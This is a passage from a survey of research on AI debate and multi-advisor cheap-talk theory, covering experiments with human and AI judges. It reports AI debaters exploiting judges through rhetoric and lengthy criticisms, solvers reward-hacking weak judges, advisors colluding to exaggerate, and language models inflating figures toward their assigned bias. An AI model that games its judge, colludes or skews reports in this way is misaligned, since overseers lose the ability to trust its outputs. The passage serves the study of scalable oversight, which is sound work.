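*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limits with a simpler set of rules that covers the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. Her chance of escaping exposure in ten such debates in a row is about 5 percent.

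If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50. The rules let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

The number of debates needed rises quickly if settling each paper requires another debate of the same kind. With five levels, Bob's chance of exposing a lie falls to about 1 in 1,000, so the debaters would need about 3,000 debates to catch it with 95 percent probability. Checking everything would require examining more than nine billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for verdicts.

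The stability requirement excludes many mathematical proofs, because one wrong step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument, and debate could be used for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. None of these theorems allows for a judge who is systematically wrong about the simple questions at the end of a debate.

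### Experiments with human judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an answer. In many of them the experimenter assigns the answer, which is wrong half the time, so the advisor wants the judge to accept the answer whether or not it is right.

Results up to 2024 depended heavily on what the judge could see. In studies from 2022, short debates about a long text did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that was hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such information advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

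More recent experiments test people who may start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised the accuracy of people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

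The improvement leaves judges only modestly better than chance. Irving and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be more reliable than one judge. In this experiment, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when groups of judges voted and more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further improvement.

Debaters can also win over human judges with methods unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device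 swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of an average attempt. But they did not train the debaters to exploit people's weaknesses, and a system trained to win could find stronger methods.

The judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey's analysis suggests treating such a difference as a warning, because a debate whose outcome depends strongly on speaking order probably doesn't track the truth. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This may only mean that more careful people look at physical evidence, but it fits the view that debate helps when it directs the judge's attention to something the judge can assess.

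### Experiments with AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do most of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate made some models more accurate judges and others less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments when the researchers gave the models no prior belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
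|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did no better than chance after hearing both sides.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in most earlier work. The researchers scored the judges on a 100-point scale that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

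Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

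The experiments above used models that had not learned to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training of this kind, the solver learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, so its reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

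The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training with rewards based on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but declined without it. This stability may matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with would not know when to stop training.

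At first, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favoured, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words. They think training by debate will usually end with debaters exploiting the judge unless the rules prevent it. The limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A judge of open-ended research would also face arguments much harder to test than a numerical answer.

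### If nothing can be checked

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, know which of two answers is right, but each cares only about winning and the judge cannot check anything they say. The debate then cannot help the judge, for the same reason that the rival heat pump and boiler assistants were useless when they could not commit. Each debater can use the same arguments whether right or wrong, so the truth does not affect either one's chance of winning.

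This is true of any judge, however intelligent, and of debates of any length. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss. If nobody ever reveals the coin, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether it landed heads or tails.

Checking changes this because some arguments that work for an honest debater fail for a liar. If Alice is wrong about the number of primes, she cannot use the argument she would have used if she were right, because Bob can point the judge to a number such as 91.

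Talk can also be informative without any checking if the advisors care about the decision. Krishna and Morgan's opposed advisors can reveal everything through rebuttals because an advisor who wants the investment to be $5,000 too high does not want it to be $20,000 too high. Any remaining reluctance to lie could also help, since the argument about Alice assumes she has none. Training debaters only to win gives them no reason to care about the decision and may weaken any reluctance to lie. The accuracy of the verdicts then depends on which statements the judge can check and whether the judge checks them.

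## Whether the results survive errors, shared biases and collusion

A user who cannot check any statement can still compare what two advisors report. Results on such comparisons assume that both advisors read the facts perfectly, that they do not coordinate, and that the user may believe anything when the reports disagree. Whether these assumptions are harmless depends on the scheme, because different schemes fail for different reasons. Optimists about consulting several AI systems regard the assumptions as harmless simplifications, while sceptics reply that real systems misread documents and resemble one another, so full revelation is an artefact of the model.

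### What small errors do to the lower report

Suppose two advisors each want the user to invest $5,000 too much, and the user invests the lower of the two sums they report. If both advisors know the right sum exactly, neither gains by exaggerating.

Now suppose each advisor can misread the accounts by $100 in either direction. For example, the right sum is $40,000, but the first advisor reads $39,900 and the second reads $40,100. If the first reports its reading, the user invests $39,900. If it adds $200 or more, the user invests $40,100, which the first advisor prefers. Exaggerating has no effect when the other advisor's reading is the same or lower. So exaggerating sometimes helps an advisor and never hurts it, as long as the other is honest.

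When both advisors exaggerate, they do so by a limited amount. A report affects the investment only when it is the lower one, so each advisor does best to report the sum it would want in that case. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, each advisor adds about $5,056 to its reading: $5,000 for its bias and $56 because the lower reading is probably too low. The lower report is then $5,000 above the right sum on average. Smaller errors reduce the $56 but not the $5,000. If the biases differ and the errors are very small, the lower report exceeds the right sum by about the smaller bias.

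A user who sticks to the rule therefore does about as well as one who delegates the decision to the less biased advisor. That is still much better than the typical error of $12,600 when one such advisor only gives advice. But a user free to correct the reports would subtract $5,000, the advisors would add more, and the exaggeration would escalate as it does with a single advisor.

### Schemes that tolerate errors

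Some schemes are more robust because they treat no combination of reports as a disagreement. *Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2014) splits the information into two parts that are nearly useless separately.

Applying their idea to the investment example means dividing the $100,000 into 49 equal ranges, each about $2,040 wide, and grouping them into seven blocks of seven. The first advisor reports the position of the right range within its block, from 1 to 7. The second adds that position to the number of the block and reports the total, subtracting 7 if it exceeds 7. If the right sum is $40,000, it falls in position 6 of block 3, so the advisors report 6 and 2. The user works out the block from the two numbers and invests $39,800, the middle of the range.

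If the first advisor reports 5 instead, the user reads the two numbers as position 5 of block 4 and invests $52,000. An advisor who wants $45,000 prefers $39,800 to $52,000. Any lie by one advisor moves the investment by at least $12,200, which is too far to benefit an advisor whose bias is $5,000 or less in either direction. The typical error is about $590.

Honest advisors could report any pair of numbers, so the user never has to decide how to react to an impossible pair. The scheme also works if each advisor usually reads the right sum exactly but on rare occasions reads a random figure. More generally, Ambrus and Lu show that reports can come arbitrarily close to fully revealing the state if the range of states is large relative to the biases and such errors are rare enough.

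Small errors on every question are more damaging. If the errors have a standard deviation of $100, the two advisors' readings fall on different sides of a boundary about once in 18 questions, and the user then invests at least $13,000 too much or too little. An advisor whose reading is near a boundary would change its report to try to avoid this, which would give the other advisor a reason to change its reports too. These changes could spread until the scheme fails even far from the boundary.

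Ambrus and Lu offer two solutions. In the first, a neutral mediator passes on the advisors' readings if they are compatible and otherwise causes a wildly wrong decision. This requires an unlimited range of possible decisions. In the second, which works only for some kinds of error, one advisor first announces where the boundaries between intervals should go, so that both readings fall safely within the same interval. Ambrus and Lu leave open how much advisors can reveal in a single round when small errors are always present.

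More advisors can also help. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (Battaglini, 2004) found that advisors with noisy signals never reveal everything, because each becomes less truthful as the user tries to combine more signals. But the loss shrinks to zero as the signals become more precise. The same happens as the number of advisors grows, even if each remains inaccurate and all have large, similar biases. *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders* (Rubanov, 2025) constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as advisors are added. It holds even if advisors occasionally receive random readings, and it needs only two possible messages per advisor.

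Only reports of ranges pass Lu's stricter test, which covers a broad class of beliefs about small errors. The *Online Appendix for Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2016) gives a rule for the lengths of these ranges in the uniform case. At each boundary one advisor changes its message, and the next range is longer than the one before by four times that advisor's bias, or shorter by that amount if the bias is downward.

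With opposed biases, the lengths of the ranges can therefore go up and down instead of growing steadily. If the biases are $1,000 each way, the lengths can alternate between about $80 and $4,080, for a typical error of about $1,200, compared with $5,700 for one of these advisors alone. If both advisors lean upward, each range must be longer than the last by at least four times the smaller bias. The more biased advisor then adds nothing, even though the two could reveal everything if their readings were perfect.

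### How the user must react to disagreement

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the user should believe after a pair of reports that should never occur, and some of the full-revelation results rely on this. When two opposed advisors with biases of $5,000 reported $42,000 and $40,000, the user deterred lying by investing $32,000. A user who is free to choose would invest that amount only if it believed that the right sum was about $32,000, and therefore that both advisors had lied.

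A restriction called unprejudiced beliefs, which economists use for games with several informed parties, rules this out. If one advisor's departure from the equilibrium could explain the reports, the user must not assume that both departed. The user then believes the right sum is either $40,000 or $42,000 and invests something in between, which rewards whichever advisor lied. Truthful reporting by opposed advisors is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The lower-report rule satisfies the restriction, because the user can believe that only the higher report was false.

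Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, impose a different condition, that a small disagreement between advisors must lead to only a small reaction from the user. They find that if full revelation is possible, it is generally possible under this condition too, even when the advisors' biases are arbitrarily large. A large bias limits the directions in which the user can move the decision as a punishment, but if a big move in one of those directions is feasible, so is a small one.

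They also show where full revelation fails when the user knows the directions of the biases. It fails if, at any smooth point on the edge of the feasible decisions, some mixture of the two biases points straight inward, because any decision that is bad for both advisors would then be outside the feasible set. When the user divided $100,000 between a bakery, a bicycle shop and savings, full revelation failed if one advisor wanted to move money from the shop to the bakery and the other wanted more for the shop. An equal mixture of these aims points towards the bakery alone, which is straight inward from the edge where the bakery should get nothing, so full revelation fails at that edge.

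This result offers limited reassurance about errors because Meyer and colleagues assume that neither the advisors nor the user expects them. The lower-report rule passes their test because an unexpected misreading of $100 changes the investment by at most $100. Once the advisors know that misreadings happen, they exaggerate by their full bias under this rule. With the number code, rare errors leave the advisors' incentives intact, but two nearly identical readings can produce a huge mistake.

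### When lying has a cost

A penalty for lying made a single advisor much more informative, so one might expect it to restore full revelation with two. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed advisors who both know the facts and face larger penalties for larger lies, and a user who chooses between only two actions.

Suppose the user must decide whether to buy a business that may be worth up to $50,000 more or less than its price, with every value equally likely. One AI system favours buying. If the user buys, it gains the business's value minus its price, plus $10,000. Exaggerating by $10,000 costs it $5,000, and an exaggeration twice as large costs four times as much. A second system is biased against buying by the same amount.

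This model has no babbling equilibrium, in which the user ignores both systems. If the user did ignore them, they would tell the truth because lying would lower their payoffs, and the user would then have a reason to listen. But some lying occurs in every equilibrium. If both systems always told the truth, the user would still have to decide how to act if one report was just above the price and the other just below it. Whichever action the user chose, one of the systems could bring about the action it prefers with a tiny lie that barely lowered its payoff.

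In some equilibria the user always makes the right choice, but these depend on the user holding strange beliefs. In one of them, the system that favours buying claims a surplus of $14,100 for every good business whose surplus is smaller. This is the largest claim it would be willing to make for a business worth exactly its price. The other system tells the truth, and the user refuses to buy after any smaller claim from the first. So if both systems truthfully reported a surplus of $8,000, the user would refuse to buy even though both reports favour buying. Vaccari proves that requiring unprejudiced beliefs rules out every equilibrium in which the user always chooses correctly.

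In the equilibria he considers plausible, both systems tell the truth unless the decision is close, in which case they mix truth and lies. In this example, both are truthful whenever the value differs from the price by more than $5,000. For closer decisions, the user follows whichever report is more extreme and is sometimes wrong.

Whether a second system is worth having depends on what the first would have done alone, and the theory allows a wide range of outcomes. In one equilibrium, a sceptical user buys only after a claim of at least $14,100 and always makes the right choice with one system. At the other extreme, the system claims a surplus of $5,000 for every business worth within $5,000 of its price, and the user buys them all. An analysis could therefore find that competition helps or hurts, depending on which of these equilibria it uses for comparison.

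*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) addresses this by applying the same restrictions to the cases with one advisor and with two. The user considers only states in which the reports could have been worth sending, and treats a higher report as better news for buying. If the advisor sends the same report in many different states, the user must interpret it no more favourably to the advisor than the least favourable of the reports close to it. These restrictions select the least informative equilibrium with one advisor and the mixed equilibrium with two.

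On this comparison, the second advisor always helps the user if the two advisors are mirror images. In the example, adding the second advisor cuts the expected loss from wrong decisions by about 82 percent. If the advisors are unequal, the second one helps if its cost of lying is high enough, because it can then expose the first one's exaggerations without adding many of its own. The conclusion depends on the third restriction, which Sanesi and Vaccari describe as a selection assumption that does not follow from Bayes' rule. They also find that better decisions for the user can lower total welfare, because a mistaken purchase may benefit an advisor more than it harms the user.

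### Advisors who exaggerate together

The lower-report rule is also vulnerable to advisors who act together. If the right sum to invest is $40,000 and two advisors want the user to invest $5,000 and $10,000 more than that, both gain by agreeing to add the smaller bias and report $45,000.

The advisors do not need a binding agreement, because neither gains by telling the truth when the other reports $45,000, as long as the user takes the lower report at face value. Asking them in separate conversations stops them from negotiating, but two copies of one model might still exaggerate by the same amount because they answer the same question in the same way.

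Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studies what a user can learn from advisors who collude in what they disclose, if the user can set the rules in advance. Under fairly general conditions, full disclosure is possible if and only if the resulting decision is Pareto undominated for the advisors, meaning that no other decision would make some of them better off and none worse off. Full disclosure is therefore impossible with two upward-biased advisors, who both prefer a higher sum to the right one, but possible with two opposed advisors, because any change that pleases one displeases the other.

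With squared losses, this test amounts to the convex-hull condition from the model of competing AI providers, that some weighted average of the biases is zero. Battaglini's scheme for two businesses fails it unless the biases are exactly opposed. Suppose one advisor wants $30,000 too much in the bakery and the other $20,000 too much in the shop, and the user asks each about the other's business. If they agree to overstate their answers by $10,000 each, the user invests $10,000 too much in both businesses. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the first advisor's squared loss falls from 900 to 500 and the second's from 400 to 200. Adding a third advisor who wanted less in both businesses could make such a bargain impossible, because some weighted average of the three biases would then be zero.

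### Models that make the same mistakes

Collusion requires advisors to coordinate in distorting what they know, but AI systems can also agree on a falsehood because they have learned the same things. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

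A second opinion is less useful when models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model disagrees with 93 percent of the first one's mistakes, and an answer on which they agree is right 98 percent of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. The second model then disagrees with only 64 percent of the first one's mistakes, and a shared answer is right 91 percent of the time, which is still better than the 80 percent for one model alone.

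Shared errors also limit how accurate a large panel can be. If each advisor's reading has a typical error of $5,000 and the correlation between any two errors is one half, the average of any number of honest readings still has a typical error of at least $3,500.

However, shared information makes it easier to keep advisors honest. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) point out in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* that comparing reports cannot expose lies if the experts' information is unrelated. Lies are therefore easiest to detect when the advisors would make the same mistakes, but correcting mistakes requires advisors who make different ones.

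Advisors may also report honestly, but only on what they chose to find out. In the model of Atakan and colleagues, two experts with the same aims openly choose what to investigate before giving advice. Suppose a project has a one-third chance of being good, and both experts want the user to invest regardless. They can both run a test that passes every good project and half of the bad ones. If the user rejects the project whenever their reports differ, neither expert gains by lying. The outcome is the same as when a single expert commits to a reporting rule, and the user gains nothing from the advice. Two AI systems that rely on the same flattering benchmark could similarly confirm each other's reports without lying.

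### Choosing whom to ask

A user choosing among several systems may have to give up some accuracy to get better alignment. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who has some information of their own and can consult a closely aligned advisor with poorer information, a more biased advisor with better information, or both. Each piece of information is either a favourable or an unfavourable signal, and favourable signals are more likely in higher states.

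Adding a second advisor can make the first less honest. Suppose the user has one signal about the right sum to invest, and an advisor has another that is equally precise. Changing the advisor's report from unfavourable to favourable raises the investment by $25,000. An advisor with an upward bias of up to $12,500 tells the truth, because a lie would push the investment too far above the sum it prefers. If a second truthful advisor is added, with a signal that is almost as precise, each report moves the investment by only about $20,000, so the first advisor is honest only if its bias is below about $10,000.

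If the better-informed advisor has a bias of $11,000, the user should consult it alone, which gives a typical error of about $20,400. Consulting the aligned advisor as well would lower the error to about $18,300 if both told the truth. But it would actually make the better-informed advisor's reports uninformative, leaving the user with only the aligned advisor's less accurate information.

As the better-informed advisor's bias rises from a low level, the leader may first consult both advisors, then drop the aligned one to keep the other honest, and finally consult only the aligned one. The same reversal can occur when the aligned advisor is less useful because its information partly duplicates what the leader already knows. Migrow and colleagues find that if the leader is unsure how biased the better-informed advisor is, a higher chance that it is aligned can justify consulting both again.

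## Whether people and language models talk as the theory predicts

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the advisor must predict how the principal will react to each message, and the principal must infer what each message means given that reasoning. If real speakers don't reason this way, the theory may predict too little truthful information from a single advisor and too much from a pair.

*Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* sums up 25 years of experiments in which economists had students play the game. Advisors convey less information as the two sides' preferences diverge, as the theory predicts, but there is little or no sign of the partition. Instead, advisors add something to the true figure, and language models do much the same.

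### What people reveal

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles so that no two met more than once. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The advisor saw it and sent a number, and the principal then chose an action from 1 to 9. The principal earned most by matching the state, while the advisor wanted an action higher than that by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. With a bias of 4, half the length of the scale, babbling is the only equilibrium.

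The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

| Bias | State and message, equilibrium | State and message, actual | State and action, equilibrium | State and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, but at every bias above 0.5 they were more informative than the theory allows, a pattern economists call overcommunication. With a bias of 4, the average state was 2.9 when the message was 1 and 6.0 when it was 9. In a babbling equilibrium, both averages would be 5.

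The principals used the extra information poorly. With a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Some trusted the messages too much, and others discounted honest reports. Cai and Wang calculate that a principal who responded ideally to the actual messages would have earned 76.6.

The advisors also moved the average action in the direction they wanted, which equilibrium rules out. With a bias of 4, the average action was 5.6 and the average state was 4.9, so the advisors got about a sixth of the shift they wanted. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* looked for such a shift in Cai and Wang's data and found that advisors biased the principals' choices.

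Later experiments also found that people communicate more than the theory predicts. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) ran a similar game with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. The correlations between states, messages and actions were about 0.3 even when the bias was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found overcommunication among Taiwanese students too, though play was closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states.

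The missing partition might only reflect the number of messages available, since someone who can name any figure has little reason to think in ranges. Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, allowed only two messages, "High" and "Low", about a number between −100 and 100. When the advisor wanted the action to be 30 too high, in equilibrium it would say "Low" only for numbers below −60. Students who had to choose a dividing line in advance put it close to 0 on average, where an honest advisor would. When the advisor wanted the action to be 60 too high, the theory predicted that the messages would carry no information, but they still carried some.

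### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

People might overcommunicate because they dislike lying or care about the other player. They might also fail to think far enough ahead, which economists model with levels of reasoning. At the lowest level, an advisor tells the truth and a principal believes it. An advisor one level up expects to be believed, so it states the action it wants, which is the state plus the bias. A principal at that level expects this and subtracts the bias. An advisor at the next level expects the subtraction and exaggerates further.

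Cai and Wang classified the 32 students who played 31 rounds with a bias of 4 by how they behaved as advisors. Two usually told the truth, eight usually stated the action they wanted, and ten usually sent a 9 regardless of the state. Four came close to the highest-scoring strategy, and eight fitted no type. Against the principals' actual behaviour, telling the truth would have earned 22.8 points a round, compared with 46.1 for stating the desired action and 50.3 for the highest-scoring strategy.

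Wang and colleagues tracked advisors' eyes as they studied a table of payoffs. The advisors looked about five times longer at the row for the true state than at any other row, as though they could not imagine being someone who did not know the state. Their pupils widened more before larger lies, which fits either guilt or mental effort. But the half who looked more often at the principal's payoffs told bigger lies, which is hard to explain by guilt.

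*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tested the two explanations against each other. Students in the same role worked in teams of two and exchanged opinions on how to play, so the researchers could read their reasons. Most advisors who told the truth did so because it was the best response to what they expected the principal to do, although those expectations were often wrong. The same students also did a task in which they could earn money by lying to the experimenter, without affecting any other player. Honesty in that task poorly predicted honesty in the game. Whether the other player would be paid for the round also made no difference to honesty in the game, although it should have if advisors told the truth out of concern for that player.

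Even advisors with no conflict of interest can fail to think about how their advice will be received. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) asked students to advise a principal who shared their aims but suspected them of always pushing one option. The best policy was to recommend a compromise whenever the principal would reject the ideal choice. In the first round, 21 percent of advisors did this and 63 percent told the truth. The share who compromised rose to 45 percent by the twentieth round, and to 78 percent when advisors could choose a recommendation for each way the principal might respond. If advisors had told the truth because they strongly disliked lying, that last figure would have been low.

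The evidence somewhat favors limited reasoning but is not conclusive. Minozzi and Woon expected the students who had to write down a complete plan to think further ahead and reveal less, but those students revealed more. This suggests that people rely on rules of thumb instead of reasoning a fixed number of steps. Models in which people trust one another have also explained some cheap-talk data better than models based on levels of reasoning.

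Experience seems to change how people play only in some settings. Cai and Wang saw no trend over 31 rounds. They contrast this with a 60-round experiment from 2001 in which everyone saw a summary of how other pairs had played. Advisors in that experiment became more guarded and principals less gullible. Users who could compare an AI advisor's past advice with how it turned out for other people would be closer to the situation in the 2001 experiment.

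AI advisors' openness could last as models become more capable if it comes from a trained tendency to avoid lying, but it should fade if it comes from shallow reasoning.

### Two speakers in the laboratory

There is less evidence on settings with several advisors. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisors report at the same time on a single number, with each advisor's bias known only to that advisor. The equilibrium predictions did not match their behavior well. Both advisors exaggerated, increasingly so as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Competition did not curb the exaggeration, and neither limited reasoning nor learning about the other players fully explained why it grew.

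Laboratory results fit the theory better when the question has two dimensions, the case in which Battaglini showed that two advisors can reveal everything. Principals identify the state significantly more often with two advisors than with one. They identify it less reliably when the equilibrium depends on implausible beliefs about reports that should never occur. Theorists found the same weakness in some schemes for opposed advisors, and it appears even when the advisors read the state without error.

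### What eight language models said

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the advisor. Each prompt stated θ to six decimal places, the bias and the model's goal, and asked for one short message without an explanation. Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers collected 39,569 messages across five biases and several wordings of the prompt.

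A statistical procedure, rather than a human principal, estimated θ from each message, using the same model's other messages to infer what such a message usually meant. The table gives the mutual information on the scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation), averaged over all models except Llama, which broke the format rules in 16 percent of its answers.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
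|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As with people, the models' messages became less informative as the bias grew but stayed far more informative than the theory allows. The models typically stated θ + b instead of dividing the scale into ranges. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. A model that always stated exactly θ + b would score close to 1 at every bias, so the decline in the table means the reports became less regular as the bias rose.

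In Cai and Wang's terms, the models behaved like advisors who expect to be believed and state the action they want. Their messages were about equally informative whether the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff or said that accurate and honest communication was important.

These messages may not have been lies. Most were bare numbers, and an advisor that sends "0.45" when the state is 0.40 could be misreporting the state or accurately stating what it would like the principal to do. A user who cannot tell which is meant may still be misled.

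### The partition appears when a model is told its size

When asked which action each side would prefer, the reasoning models gave both answers correctly in 41 of 45 tests, compared with 39 of 60 for the other models. Yet none of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium on its own.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the ranges begin and end. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the correct range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four other models almost never did.

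This could reflect calculation or memory, because the formula is standard and was probably in the training data. To tell which, the researchers wrote instructions specifying a number of ranges that no equilibrium can have at that bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a range from the true equilibrium in up to 35 percent of messages. The other models almost never did. GPT-5.5 instead sent labels such as "Interval 9" that fit the impossible number, so its earlier success may show only that it can reproduce a partition of whatever size it is given.

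The researchers' first analysis missed the reasoning models' success. It treated the first number in every message as the advisor's figure, so it recorded "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-range partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the analysis counted two ranges and estimated the mutual information at 0.17. The corrected estimate is 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium value. A second mistake, in the formula for counting ranges, prevented the analysis from finding more than two in any data.

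They corrected both mistakes and added a check that needs no statistical estimate. The check extracts the stated range from the text and compares it with the true partition. The finding that models state θ + b did not depend on the faulty step, because those messages were plain numbers.

### Why vagueness would not have paid

Vagueness would have increased the models' losses in this experiment, so being precise doesn't show that they are too honest to be strategic. The statistical principal learned each model's reporting pattern. If a model always added b, the principal subtracted it and chose θ, so the model lost only b². Under the partition, the model's loss at a bias of 0.04 would have been about nine times as large. Telling the models the number of ranges raised their own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons.

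A principal who learns the advisor's rule from the full record of its messages in effect holds the advisor to that rule. The experiment is therefore closer to a game with commitment than to cheap talk. With commitment, this kind of advisor prefers to reveal everything. In cheap talk, a model whose principal always subtracts b would gain by adding 2b. The models had no chance to discover this, because each prompt was a separate game and the model never learned what the principal did.

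The models' openness therefore has at least three possible explanations. They may be responding as if the reader will take their figure literally, which would make θ + b their best message. They may have a trained habit of giving precise numbers. Or they may be responding to the fact that vagueness gains them nothing with a principal who has learned their habits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them, and they propose testing this next.

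The results also do not show how a model would talk if it had acquired its bias in training. For example, a sales assistant rewarded for thousands of purchases might learn which phrases make people buy.

### What such an advisor does to its user

In the investment example with a bias of $4,000, an advisor that follows the models' habit recommends $44,000 when the right sum is $40,000. A user who knows the bias subtracts it and invests the right sum. A user who takes the figure literally invests $4,000 too much, the same result as letting the advisor decide. Both users do better than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

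The table shows typical errors on $100,000. The second column is a rough estimate from the models' median losses and allows for the irregularity of their reports. The third gives the errors if the advisor adds exactly b.

| Bias | User who has learned the model's habits | User who takes the figure literally | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | under $300 | $1,000 | $5,700 |
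| $4,000 | $600 | $4,000 | $11,500 |
| $8,000 | $3,400 | $8,000 | $16,200 |
| $12,000 | $4,300 | $12,000 | $18,800 |

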